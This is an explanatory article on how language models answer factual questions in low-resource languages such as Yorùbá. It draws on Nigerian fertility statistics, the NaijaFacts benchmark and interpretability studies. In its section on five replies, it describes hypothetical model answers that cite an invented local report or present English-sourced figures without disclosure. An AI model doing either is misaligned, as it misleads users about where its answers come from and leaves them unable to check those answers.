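# Truthfulness and invented citations when a language has little text online

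## What can go wrong when a language has little text online

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these assistants much as they would use an encyclopedia, in whatever language they speak. The models learned from text that developers gathered largely from the web, where English dominates. Yorùbá, which about 50 million people speak in Nigeria, Benin and Togo, barely appears there.

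Researchers call Yorùbá a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is online, and so little is in a model's training data, however many people speak it. Someone who asks a factual question in such a language may get a false answer, a true answer with no source, or a citation to a document that doesn't exist. All of these failures happen in English too, but a shortage of text affects each one differently.

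### Stored knowledge and retrieval

During training, software gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The error is usually measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that piece. At p = 0.9 the error is about 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The model learns facts through many such adjustments, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, thousands of documents mention that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria, so thousands of small adjustments make that statement more probable, and the model ends up completing the sentence correctly nearly every time. Stored knowledge is whatever a model can state from training alone.

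Training adjusts the model only a few times for a fact that rarely appears in the text. Similar sentences with an older Nigerian figure or a figure for Ghana pull the prediction toward those figures instead. Because training rewards likely continuations, the model still produces a number in equally fluent prose, but the number may be for another year or country. Two earlier tests, PopQA and Head-to-Tail, support this. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as showing that recall drops sharply for people, places and things that are less popular online.

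The form of the text may matter as well as its quantity. Nigeria's official statistics are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training data is mostly prose. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that this is why models learn the figures so badly. Their guess is plausible, but they leave the obvious experiment, adding the tables to the training data, for later work.

With retrieval, by contrast, a search system finds documents and places passages from them in the model's input, ahead of the question. The model uses that text when it writes its answer, and its parameters don't change. A figure that appears on only one web page can therefore reach the user correctly, provided that the search finds the page and the model reads it properly. The system also has a record of which pages it fetched. A model working from training alone has no such record, because its parameters blend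 everything that went into them. When it names a source, it predicts what a source would look like at that point, just as it predicts any other text.

Retrieval is still limited by the shortage of text. If no page in Yorùbá answers the question, the system has to use pages in another language, pages about something else, or its stored knowledge.

### How uneven the supply is

Wikipedia offers a convenient first measure of how much text a language has online, because it has 348 active language editions, each with a running count of its articles. The speaker totals below are rough and include second-language speakers. The article counts are from December 2026, except Igbo's, which is from August 2025.

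| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles | Articles per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 7,274,229 | 5 |
| Hausa | 90 million | 122,404 | 1.4 |
| Yorùbá | 50 million | 41,392 | 0.8 |
| Igbo | 30 million | 57,182 | 1.9 |
| Waray | 3.6 million | 1,267,104 | 350 |

English has about thirty times as many speakers as Yorùbá and about 176 times as many articles, which is roughly what one would expect. Waray, in the last row, is a regional language of the Philippines, yet its encyclopedia is thirty times the size of the Yorùbá one. Automated programs generated most of the Waray articles, and the edition has fewer than a hundred active users.

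An article count is a count of pages, and a page may be a long essay or one line. Counts can also change for reasons that have little to do with how much people write. The Hausa edition grew from 65,572 articles in August 2025 to its present size, an increase of 87 percent in sixteen months, but this is unlikely to mean that a Hausa speaker can now find nearly twice as much to read.

The article count can also underestimate how well models handle a language. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, far fewer than any language in the table. Yet the eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested lost less accuracy in Pidgin than in Hausa, Igbo or Yorùbá, presumably because Pidgin derives from English and a model can read much of it as English. The count also doesn't measure which subjects the articles cover, so the Yorùbá edition could double in size and still have no more tables of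 birth rates.

### A question about Nigeria's birth rate

Suppose someone asks an assistant in Yorùbá what Nigeria's total fertility rate was in 2023. Yorùbá is the query language, the language the user asks in. The question comes from NaijaFacts, a set of test questions on Nigerian official statistics.

The official figure is 4.8 children per woman. It appears in the National Population Commission's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023–24* (2024), for which interviewers took pregnancy histories from 39,050 women between December 2023 and May 2024. The total fertility rate is an estimate of how many children women would bear on average over a lifetime if, at every age, they had them at the rate that the survey found for women of that age. The survey found 77 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19, then 209, 233, 209, 134, 72 and 24 in the successive five-year groups up to age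 49. A woman spends five years in each group, so the rate is

5 × (77 + 209 + 233 + 209 + 134 + 72 + 24) / 1,000 = 4.79

which rounds to 4.8. Strictly speaking, this isn't a figure for the calendar year 2023. It covers the 36 months before each interview, a window that runs from about the end of 2020 to the spring of 2024. Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Information and National Orientation attaches the same 4.8 to the year 2024.

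Other sources give different fertility rates for Nigeria. *Nigeria fertility rate dropped to record low in four years* (Obokoh, 2024), on the Nigerian business site Nairametrics, gives 5.076 for 2023, taken from the data website Macrotrends. A newer official survey, the National Population Commission's *Nigeria Mini-Demographic and Health Survey 2025-26* (2026), gives 4.2, but for the three years before interviews that began in December 2025. Graders have to choose one of these series before they can mark an answer right or wrong. NaijaFacts uses official statistics, which make 4.8 its correct answer for 2023.

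The official source is in English, according to its catalogue entry, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24* (2024). For the newer survey, the National Population Commission finalized the questionnaires in English and then translated them into Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo, updating the translations from the previous survey. Some women may well have described their pregnancies in Yorùbá, even though the results were published in English.

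### Four properties that come apart

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world, as when a model places the Eiffel Tower in London. A faithfulness error conflicts with the text the model received or with the rest of its own output. The paper's example is a summary of a passage on climate change that includes a claim missing from the passage.

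Citations add two more properties: whether the cited work exists and, if so, whether it supports the statement, which is called attribution. An answer can have any of the four properties while lacking most of the others. Nigeria's birth rate provides examples, one of which comes from a real error in the official report.

A model might be given the Nairametrics article, which gives the figure as 5.076, but ignore it and answer 4.8 from stored knowledge. That answer is true, but it is unfaithful to the supplied text, and the model credits it to a bulletin that doesn't exist.

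A mistake by the National Population Commission shows how an answer can be faithful to its source but false. The Commission writes that the national rate fell from 6.3 in the 2008 survey to 4.8, but the chart beside that paragraph gives 5.7 as the national rate for 2008 and 6.3 as the rate for rural women. If a model receives only the paragraph and a user asks for the 2008 national rate, the answer 6.3 is faithful but wrong. If the model also invents a reference, its answer has only faithfulness out of the four properties.

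A citation can be real without supporting the claim it is attached to. For example, a model given the whole survey report might wrongly answer that the rate in 2023 was 7.0 and cite the report. The link opens and the title is right, but the report contradicts the answer.

A work has to exist to support a statement, but the statement can have that support without being true or faithful. *Nigeria’s fertility rate drop to 4.8 children per woman*, from the state broadcaster Voice of Nigeria, repeats the slip that the rate is "down from 6.3 in 2008". A model could receive the chart, answer 6.3 for 2008 anyway, and cite this article. The article is real and supports the answer, yet the answer is false and conflicts with the chart. A careful reader might check the article against the text of the survey report and find that they agree, but only because the broadcaster was reporting on that document.

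### Five replies to the same question

The best reply to the user who asked in Yorùbá about 2023 gives 4.8, names the National Population Commission's survey, and mentions that the report is in English. The source counts as local here because the Nigerian body responsible for the figure published it. A user who reads only Yorùbá still can't check the report without help, but knows what to ask somebody else to check.

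Another reply gives only the figure, 4.8, in good Yorùbá. The model took it from an English page or from English text in its training data. This is undisclosed English sourcing, which means answering in another language from English material without telling the user. Nothing in the reply is false, but the user can't distinguish it from a reply that rests on worse material. If the model had used the Macrotrends series, it would have answered 5.1 in equally confident Yorùbá, with nothing to show that the figure differs from the official survey. The operator can look up which pages the model fetched if it used retrieval, but may be unable to trace the figure to a text if the model used stored knowledge.

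A model may also simply give the wrong number. Likely wrong answers are 5.3, the result of the 2018 survey; 5.6, the rate for rural women in the 2023–24 survey; and 4.2, the national rate in the newer one. These errors are hard to notice because each figure is plausible and is true of another period or group. A reader also can't tell the cause from the number alone. If the same model also answers wrongly in English and every other language, it lacks the fact, and the loss is a knowledge effect. If it answers 4.8 in English and 5.3 in Yorùbá, the loss comes from the query language and is a language effect.

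A worse reply cites an invented local report. The model gives a figure, perhaps even 4.8, and credits it to a fertility bulletin from a state statistics office in Ibadan. This is a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, which differs from a citation that gets the details of a real work wrong. The survey report's cover is dated September 2024, for example, while The DHS Program's catalogue lists October 2024, but a citation with either month leads to the same document, whereas no correction of the month or title will lead anyone to the bulletin. Yet the user may find it hard to prove that the bulletin doesn't exist. An empty search is decent evidence against an English-language report, but where institutions put little of their work online, plenty of genuine documents would not turn up either.

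Finally, the model may abstain by answering "I don't know." If it lacks the fact and can't look it up, this is the right reply, and it is better still if it refers the user to the National Population Commission. But if the model would have answered 4.8 to the same question in English, the Yorùbá speaker goes without an answer that an English speaker gets. Common scoring methods give no credit for abstaining. Afolabi and colleagues instruct models to return only the answer, and their automated grader marks a refusal as incorrect, just as it would a confident but wrong 5.3. It also gives a 4.8 taken from the official survey no more credit than an unsupported 4.8.

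## Is the fact missing, or the language?

To tell a language effect from a knowledge effect, an experiment has to vary both the language of the question and the country it is about. Asking the birth-rate question in both Yorùbá and English varies only the language. A model that gets it wrong in both languages probably lacks the fact, but it might also do badly on such questions about any country.

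Most tests in African languages change only the language of the questions. Researchers translate general-knowledge questions from English, which tests how well a model handles Yorùbá but not whether it can answer questions about Nigeria. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They gave 29 models a translated version of MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions, and tests written by local people. The translated and local tests ranked the models in nearly the same order when the local test covered school subjects (a rank correlation of up to 0.89), but the rankings were much less similar when it covered Swedish people and events (0.51). After the researchers controlled for model size and general skill in Swedish, the translated test did not significantly help predict which models did well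 on the test of Swedish facts. That test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

### Five languages and three countries

Afolabi and colleagues designed NaijaFacts to vary both the language of a question and the country it asks about. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team then replaced Nigeria with the United Kingdom and the United States, so the question about Nigeria's fertility rate also had a version about Britain's. Where a direct swap would have sounded odd, they used the nearest local equivalent. With 100 questions, five languages and three countries, each model had 1,500 items to answer.

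The Nigerian authors took their answers from official statistics. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant looked up the official figures, and the question writers checked and corrected them.

Six of the eight models were large and general-purpose: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 from the United States, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 from China. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, were small models adapted to African languages. The prompt contained only the question, so the models had to rely on stored knowledge.

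Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers, both its own and those of the other models. It marked each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with the official answer, and accepted small differences such as 89 percent for 88.9. The team discarded nine unclear verdicts out of 16,000. No person or second model checked the grading, but the risk is fairly small here because most answers are short figures.

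A bigger limitation is that the Nigerian questions cover far fewer than 100 independent facts. Eighty-one of the answers come from one document, the 2023–24 survey report that gives the fertility rate as 4.8. The largest source for the American answers supplies only 26. A model that had learned the tables in the Nigerian report would have done well on most of the Nigerian test.

### Working the subtraction

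The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, the models average 49.7 percent accuracy on the UK and US together and 20.1 percent on Nigeria. This difference of 29.6 percentage points is the knowledge effect, since only the country changes. On Nigeria, accuracy falls from 20.1 percent in English to 11.2 percent in Yorùbá. This loss of 8.9 points is the language effect, since only the language changes. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates because it is more than three times as large.

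That ratio depends on the order of the subtraction. The whole distance from an English question about the UK or US to a Yorùbá question about Nigeria is 38.5 points, and there are two ways to split it:

- country first: 49.7 → 20.1 → 11.2, a loss of 29.6 and then 8.9
- language first: 49.7 → 27.1 → 11.2, a loss of 22.6 and then 15.9

If the switch from English to Yorùbá is counted before the switch from the UK and US to Nigeria, language accounts for more of the loss than country does. A model can't lose in Yorùbá a fact that it didn't have in English, so the language effect looks small where knowledge is already scarce. As a proportion of correct answers, the language effect hardly varies. When the questions switch from English to Yorùbá, the models lose 44 percent of their correct answers on Nigeria, 44 percent on the UK and 47 percent on the US. When the questions stay in English but switch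 from the UK and US to Nigeria, the models lose 60 percent. The knowledge effect is still larger on this scale, but not by a factor of three.

Questions about Nigeria asked in Yorùbá have the lowest accuracy in the table, at 11.2 percent. Accuracy would rise to 20.1 percent if the model handled Yorùbá as well as English, and to 27.1 percent if its Yorùbá stayed the same but it had learned as much about Nigeria as about the UK and US. Missing facts are therefore the bigger problem here too, although fixing either problem alone would still leave more than two thirds of the answers wrong.

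The averages also combine models that behave very differently. On questions about Nigeria, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 28 percent in English, and 22 and 24 percent in Yorùbá. Mistral Large 3 fell from 17 percent to 2. On questions about the UK and US, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy. The strongest models therefore mainly lack knowledge about Nigeria. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored between 66 and 79 percent on the UK and US in English, but no model passed 31 percent on Nigeria in any language.

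Afolabi and colleagues also use the two foreign countries to rule out online prominence as a cause. The web holds far more about the US than about the UK, but the models' scores for the two countries were within about a point of each other. This argument isn't very convincing, because both countries may have so much text online that more of it no longer helps. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about a country with much less.

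### Letting the models answer in English

A model might have learned a fact about Nigeria but fail to put it into Yorùbá. To test this, the researchers kept each question in its Nigerian language and asked for the answer in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, but fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. They infer that a model that fails in Yorùbá has not learned the fact.

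The experiment shows only that wording the answer causes little of the loss. The question was still in Yorùbá, so a model that misread it the first time could misread it again. The change also had little to fix, because all but eleven of the Nigerian answers are numbers, such as 4.8, which are written the same way in both languages.

One of the test's items makes it hard to accept the broader claim. The question was about the age range of women interviewed in the Nigerian survey, which is 15 to 49. All eight models answered correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. Four models therefore had the fact but failed to produce it when the question was in Yorùbá. The experiment can't establish whether they misunderstood the question or understood it but failed to retrieve the number.

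### Models adapted to Nigerian languages

N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 are both versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that their developers trained further on African languages. The extra training did not give them much knowledge of Nigerian statistics. N-ATLaS scored 15 percent in English and between 6 and 12 percent in the Nigerian languages. AfroLlama-V1 scored 11 percent in English and 7 percent or less in the others, including zero in Igbo, which was not part of its training.

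N-ATLaS also shows that a model can write better in one language than in another without answering more factual questions correctly in it. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and their evaluators preferred its Igbo writing to its Yorùbá. But it answered 12 percent of the factual questions correctly in Hausa, 8 percent in Yorùbá and 6 percent in Igbo.

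It is harder to tell what the adaptation achieved, because the researchers did not test the original Llama 3 for comparison. The low scores may simply reflect the size of the models. N-ATLaS averaged about 9 percent across the four Nigerian languages, the same as Qwen3, which has nearly thirty times as many parameters and beat it in English by 18 percent to 15. The extra training may have helped N-ATLaS read the questions better without teaching it the answers, but the evidence is weak because there were only 100 questions per language.

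### Culture, politics and statistics in 54 countries

The low Nigerian scores might have been specific to Nigeria, so Afolabi and colleagues wrote another 6,689 questions covering all 54 African countries. They tested only Claude Opus 5, and only in English, so the query language could not have caused the errors. The model correctly answered 97.7 percent of the questions on politics and 95.8 percent of those on culture, but only 26.0 percent of those on statistics.

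Overall accuracy ranged from 28.8 percent for Chad to 58.4 percent for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0 percent. These scores depend heavily on the mix of questions, four fifths of which were about statistics. The same model would have scored far higher on a test about Africa with equal shares of each subject.

The questions on culture and politics asked about prominent things such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so the comparison is also between famous facts and obscure ones. A similar split appears within the original Nigerian set. The models averaged 59.8 percent on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for, and 8.6 percent on questions drawn from the survey report. Those eleven are the only Nigerian questions whose answers aren't numbers, so it is unclear whether the models did worse on the rest because the facts are obscure or because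 they are numerical. Recency doesn't seem to be the problem, since accuracy was 9.2 percent on questions about the 2006 census.

Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, an earlier test on US counties, in which models' accuracy was 56.8 percent on narrative questions and below 15.5 percent on numerical ones. But the difficulty of numerical questions can't explain the whole deficit on Nigerian questions, because the British and American questions in NaijaFacts require the same kinds of number.

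### The contrary finding on everyday culture

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote roughly 7,500 pairs of questions and answers about pictures of everyday culture, in both their own language and English. The researchers tested models in two formats, one with four answer options and one where the model had to write its own answer.

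They added two existing text-only tests to gauge how well the models understood the languages. AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AfriMMLU tests general knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model scored in African languages than in English. The culture column uses the four-option format.

| Model | AfriXNLI | AfriMMLU | Everyday culture |
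|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 29.2 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 46.8 | 37.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 29.0 | 31.1 | 19.7 |

Tonja and colleagues describe the losses in the AfriXNLI column as gaps in language understanding and those in the culture column as gaps in cultural knowledge. Because the language gaps are larger, they suggest that language understanding is the main limitation. But every figure in the table is an English score minus an African-language score, so in the terms used here they are all language effects. The culture column shows how much less accurate the models are when cultural questions are in an African language rather than English, not how many cultural facts they lack, so the comparison doesn't show which problem is larger.

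The same paper's results give a rough estimate of the missing knowledge. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 percent on AfriMMLU and 78.7 percent on African culture, a difference of about 15 points. The language effect on its culture score was 2.4 points. For Gemma 3n 4B, the language effect was larger than the difference between the two tests, at 13.7 points compared with 7. These comparisons are weak because the tests contain different questions and only one uses pictures.

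The results without answer options are more informative. Gemini answered 37.8 percent of the questions correctly in English and 38.4 percent in the African languages. For Yorùbá, the figures were 44.0 percent in English and 46.2 percent in Yorùbá. The query language can't explain why Gemini missed more than 60 percent of the questions in both conditions. Either it lacked the cultural knowledge or it failed to recognize what was in the picture. But Gemma 3 27B fell from 19.8 percent in English to 6.9 percent in the African languages. Tonja and colleagues note that models also struggled with the cultural questions in English, and that both kinds of limitation contribute.

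Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of fact being tested. They argue that everyday culture is well represented on the web, so models already know it and can lose it only through language, whereas official statistics are missing to begin with. Gemini's score of 38 percent in English is hard to reconcile with the claim that models already know everyday culture. The 95.8 percent that Afolabi and colleagues report on culture is weak support for this claim, because their questions favored landmarks and other well-known things over what people eat or wear.

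Evidence from Europe also suggests that everyday facts can be hard for models. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 models thousands of questions from pub-style quizzes. The models did well on history, geography and mathematics but much worse on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four identified what is on a pin worn by the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and answered in six European languages, so the result may not apply to larger models or to African culture.

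The choice of models probably explains more of the disagreement. Tonja and colleagues tested seven models, six of which had 27 billion parameters or fewer. Those six lost much of their accuracy outside English, while the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost very little. NaijaFacts shows the same pattern on British and American facts, where the strongest models lose little accuracy and the weaker ones lose most of it. The kind of fact does affect how much a model has learned, as the 54-country test shows. But if both teams had tested only large models and used the same subtraction, they might well have agreed that missing knowledge was the bigger problem.

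### Four kinds of regional knowledge

"Culture" and "statistics" are loose categories, and a finer scheme would help to show which facts are missing. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, sorted more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions according to how the answer depends on a place. The questions come mainly from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries and 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated each one into English and assigned it to one of four types:

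- **Region-agnostic** questions have the same answer everywhere, as with a law of physics.
- **Region-conditional** questions have different answers in different places, as with a speed limit or the voting age.
- **Region-anchored** questions concern a particular place, but sources around the world document the answer, as with a country's capital.
- **Region-embedded** questions also concern a particular place, but mostly local sources document the answer, as with a traditional musical instrument.

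The table shows the average scores of the four commercial models that the researchers call frontier models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Type of question | Original language | English translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 77.2 | 75.2 | 2.0 |
| Region-conditional | 73.7 | 68.4 | 5.3 |
| Region-anchored | 83.8 | 81.7 | 2.1 |
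| Region-embedded | 69.3 | 60.8 | 8.5 |

Accuracy falls by 14.5 points from widely documented facts to locally documented ones in the original languages, and by 20.9 points in English. Because the drop also appears in English, poor command of the original language can't be its main cause. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, since nobody matched the exams for difficulty. The labels are also a weak point, because GPT-5.5 judged which facts English sources cover well and may have tended to label unfamiliar ones as local. Two people who labeled a sample of 100 questions agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

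Nigeria's fertility rate doesn't fit this scheme well. Romanou and colleagues count large-scale demographic information as region-anchored, the type on which models do best, yet GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored only 28 percent on Nigerian statistics in English. The test format probably explains much of this low score. A model with only a rough estimate of the fertility rate can pick 4.8 from a list that also offers 1.5, 2.3 and 9.0, but it needs the exact figure to answer without options. A model may also not have learned a fact that is on an English-language website, as this one is.

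Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models lack in both the original language and English. They call a question knowledge-dark if 23 models, taken together, do no better than guessing in either language. Among region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6 percent are knowledge-dark. Among countries with many questions, the share is highest for Ghana (34.2 percent) and Nigeria (30.0 percent). It is 15.2 percent for Kenya.

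This is close to the knowledge effect as defined here, but most of the 23 models are fairly small. If all four frontier models answered a question correctly and the other 19 missed it, only 17 percent of the models would be right and the question would still count as dark. On about half of Nigeria's dark questions, the models also did significantly worse than guessing. That happens when many of them pick the same wrong option, perhaps because they learned the same false claim or because the answer key contains a mistake. Some of these questions may reveal errors in the exam material rather than gaps in the models.

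### When the original language scores higher

All four frontier models did better on region-specific questions in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better in English. They seem to have difficulty with the original language in general. For instance, of the questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5 percent of the region-specific ones in the original language and 54.2 percent of the region-agnostic ones, which require no local knowledge.

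The frontier models' result has two plausible explanations. A model may retrieve a local fact more easily in the language people usually write about it in. Or the translation may have distorted the question, and Romanou and colleagues did not have people check all of GPT-5.5's translations.

Region-agnostic questions offer a partial check. Answering a question about a law of physics takes no local knowledge, so any advantage of the original language there must have another cause, such as translation. That advantage averages 2.0 points, though it reaches 5.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Subtracting 2.0 points from the 8.5-point advantage on region-embedded questions leaves 6.5 points. The same subtraction leaves almost nothing on region-anchored questions. One would expect this pattern if the original language helped models to reach local knowledge.

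Still, translation could easily damage local questions more than physics questions. The name of a dish or an instrument may have no English equivalent. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or the wording of a proverb may make no sense in English. Such damage could account for a good deal of the remaining 6.5 points.

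Studies with more careful translations suggest that translation damage isn't the whole explanation. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) paid people to translate local questions from 30 languages into English, and models still scored higher in the original for most languages. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) found much the same for frontier models on cultural questions, using translations that native speakers had vetted. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally grounded tasks, accuracy was 8.08 points lower with English translations, and the researchers suspected that translation had removed some cultural context.

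The choice of translator can shift scores in either direction. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with ones from Google Translate, every model's average fell. But in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models scored higher with a language model's translations than with human translations of the same questions, probably because the language model stayed closer to the English wording. On Belebele, a reading test, they scored 94.1 percent with the human translations, 97.7 percent with the language model's and 98.8 percent in the original English. That language model was translating from English, so GPT-5.5's translations into English may not have made the INCLUDE-2.0 questions easier in the same way. If they did, the scores understate the advantage of the original language.

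That advantage may not extend to the languages with the least text. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that it was absent or reversed mainly in languages where the models did very badly. In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score in the original languages, but it scored 23 percent in Oromo, a language with some 37 million speakers, which is slightly below the rate for guessing. The questions in NaijaFacts were also translated into English from the original Nigerian languages, yet the models still did better in English on average.

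## Answering from English knowledge without saying so

Four of the eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested could state in Yorùbá that Nigeria's survey interviewed women aged 15 to 49. They had probably learned this age range from English text, but a user couldn't tell that from a short answer in Yorùbá. Whether this matters depends partly on how a model gets from the question to the answer, which interpretability researchers study by examining the numbers it computes along the way.

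### From a Japanese question to a Japanese answer

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every piece of text. Normally only the last layer's hidden state becomes a prediction. A technique called the logit lens applies that final step early, to a layer in the middle:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of numbers used to score every word piece in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable word piece is roughly what the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

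Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They wrote 477 facts, such as a country's main religion or a musician's instrument, as unfinished sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. For a Japanese sentence about the main religion in Thailand, the sequence they describe runs like this:

1. Around layer 16, the English word for the kind of fact, "religion", becomes the top prediction at the end of the sentence.
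2. By layer 21, the English answer, "Buddhism", has replaced it.
3. In the last few layers, the Japanese word for Buddhism overtakes the English one.

The model completed only 21.3 percent of the sentences correctly. In 21.7 percent of the errors (about 17 percent of all sentences), the right English answer appeared around layer 21 but never became the right word in the language of the question. In the other 78.3 percent (about 62 percent of all sentences), the right English answer didn't appear at all.

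Failures at the last step, putting the English answer into the other language, are surprising because the model could often translate the words. When Lu and colleagues asked it to translate the answers from English, it got 56.1 percent right. They therefore averaged the model's hidden states over translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference to the hidden state at layer 21 while the model was answering. Among questions for which the model had formed the right English answer, the share it answered correctly in the other language rose from 39.6 to 67.7 percent.

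For the larger group of errors, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that began with five worked examples, and added twice that average at layer 3. The right English answer then appeared more often. With both additions, accuracy rose by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst. This worked better than telling the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Further training on such facts (fine-tuning) worked better still overall.

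So the model had learned many facts that it failed to produce outside English, which is a language effect. But Lu and colleagues studied one small model and no low-resource language, and some of the 62 percent may be facts that the model lacks in English too.

### Are the middle layers really in English?

The logit lens can only return words, so even if a hidden state represents the idea of Buddhism independently of any language, the lens returns the nearest word. In a model trained mostly on English, that word is likely to be English.

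Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, checked this by applying three techniques to the same hidden states: the ordinary logit lens; the tuned lens, which first corrects for differences between the middle and final layers; and a statistical probe they built, which compares each hidden state with those typical of text in each language. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the ordinary lens pointed to English much more often than the other two did, especially for Llama 3.1. For Apertus, a model with stronger multilingual skills, the three techniques gave more similar results, all showing that English played a small part.

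This weakens the evidence in *Paths Not Taken*, which relies on the ordinary lens and a Llama model. The additions to the hidden state are better evidence because they changed the answers, but they could work just as well if the middle layers held shared concepts that happen to lie closest to English words. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which technique is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. The tuned lens may err in the opposite direction, toward the language of the final answer.

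Other work from 2026 is divided on the English-centered account. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds that unspoken reasoning converges on an English-centered path, most clearly in high-resource languages and on problems the models solved. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), instead describes a language-independent middle stage with language-specific layers on either side. It attributes weaker performance outside English partly to words being split into fragments, which activate the middle layers less strongly than whole English words do.

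*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) makes it harder to take the logit lens literally. The researchers gave a model English recordings and English prompts, then used the lens to read the top-ranked word at hundreds of thousands of points in the middle layers. Of these words, 52.6 percent were English and 38.5 percent were Chinese. Presumably the model wasn't translating English recordings into Chinese to understand them. By the same reasoning, finding an English word in the middle layers while a model answers in Japanese doesn't prove that it translated the question into English.

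Models trained mostly on English seem to use concepts that lie close to English words. It is much less certain that they literally translate each question into English, and little of the evidence covers languages like Yorùbá. Bayazit and colleagues, for example, left out very low-resource languages.

### Which language the fact came from

Even if the middle layers were entirely English, this wouldn't show where a model learned a fact. A model could learn the date of a festival from Yorùbá text and still represent it close to English words. Researchers have to control the training data to trace a fact to its source language.

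In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could answer in Persian using facts it had learned in English. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. For one version, they removed from the Persian text every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts before training. If that version knew the facts in Persian, it must have learned them from English. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

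| Further training | Correct in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| All the Persian text | 46.6 |
| Persian text with random sentences deleted | 47.2 |
| Persian text with the subjects deleted | 32.4 |

Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the drop from 46.6 to 32.4 percent comes from the missing facts. The version without the subjects scored only 6.4 points higher than the model with no Persian training. When it answered correctly in English, it also chose the right answer in Persian 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 24.4 percent when its English answer was wrong. English knowledge therefore helped, but most of it didn't carry over to Persian.

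The carry-over was 41.5 percent for facts about internationally known subjects and 25.0 percent for facts about Persian ones. The second figure represents six facts out of 24, because the model got only 24 of the 114 Persian facts right in English. A typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English training data, compared with about 196,000 times for a typical international one. The main problem for local facts was that the English text contained so little about them.

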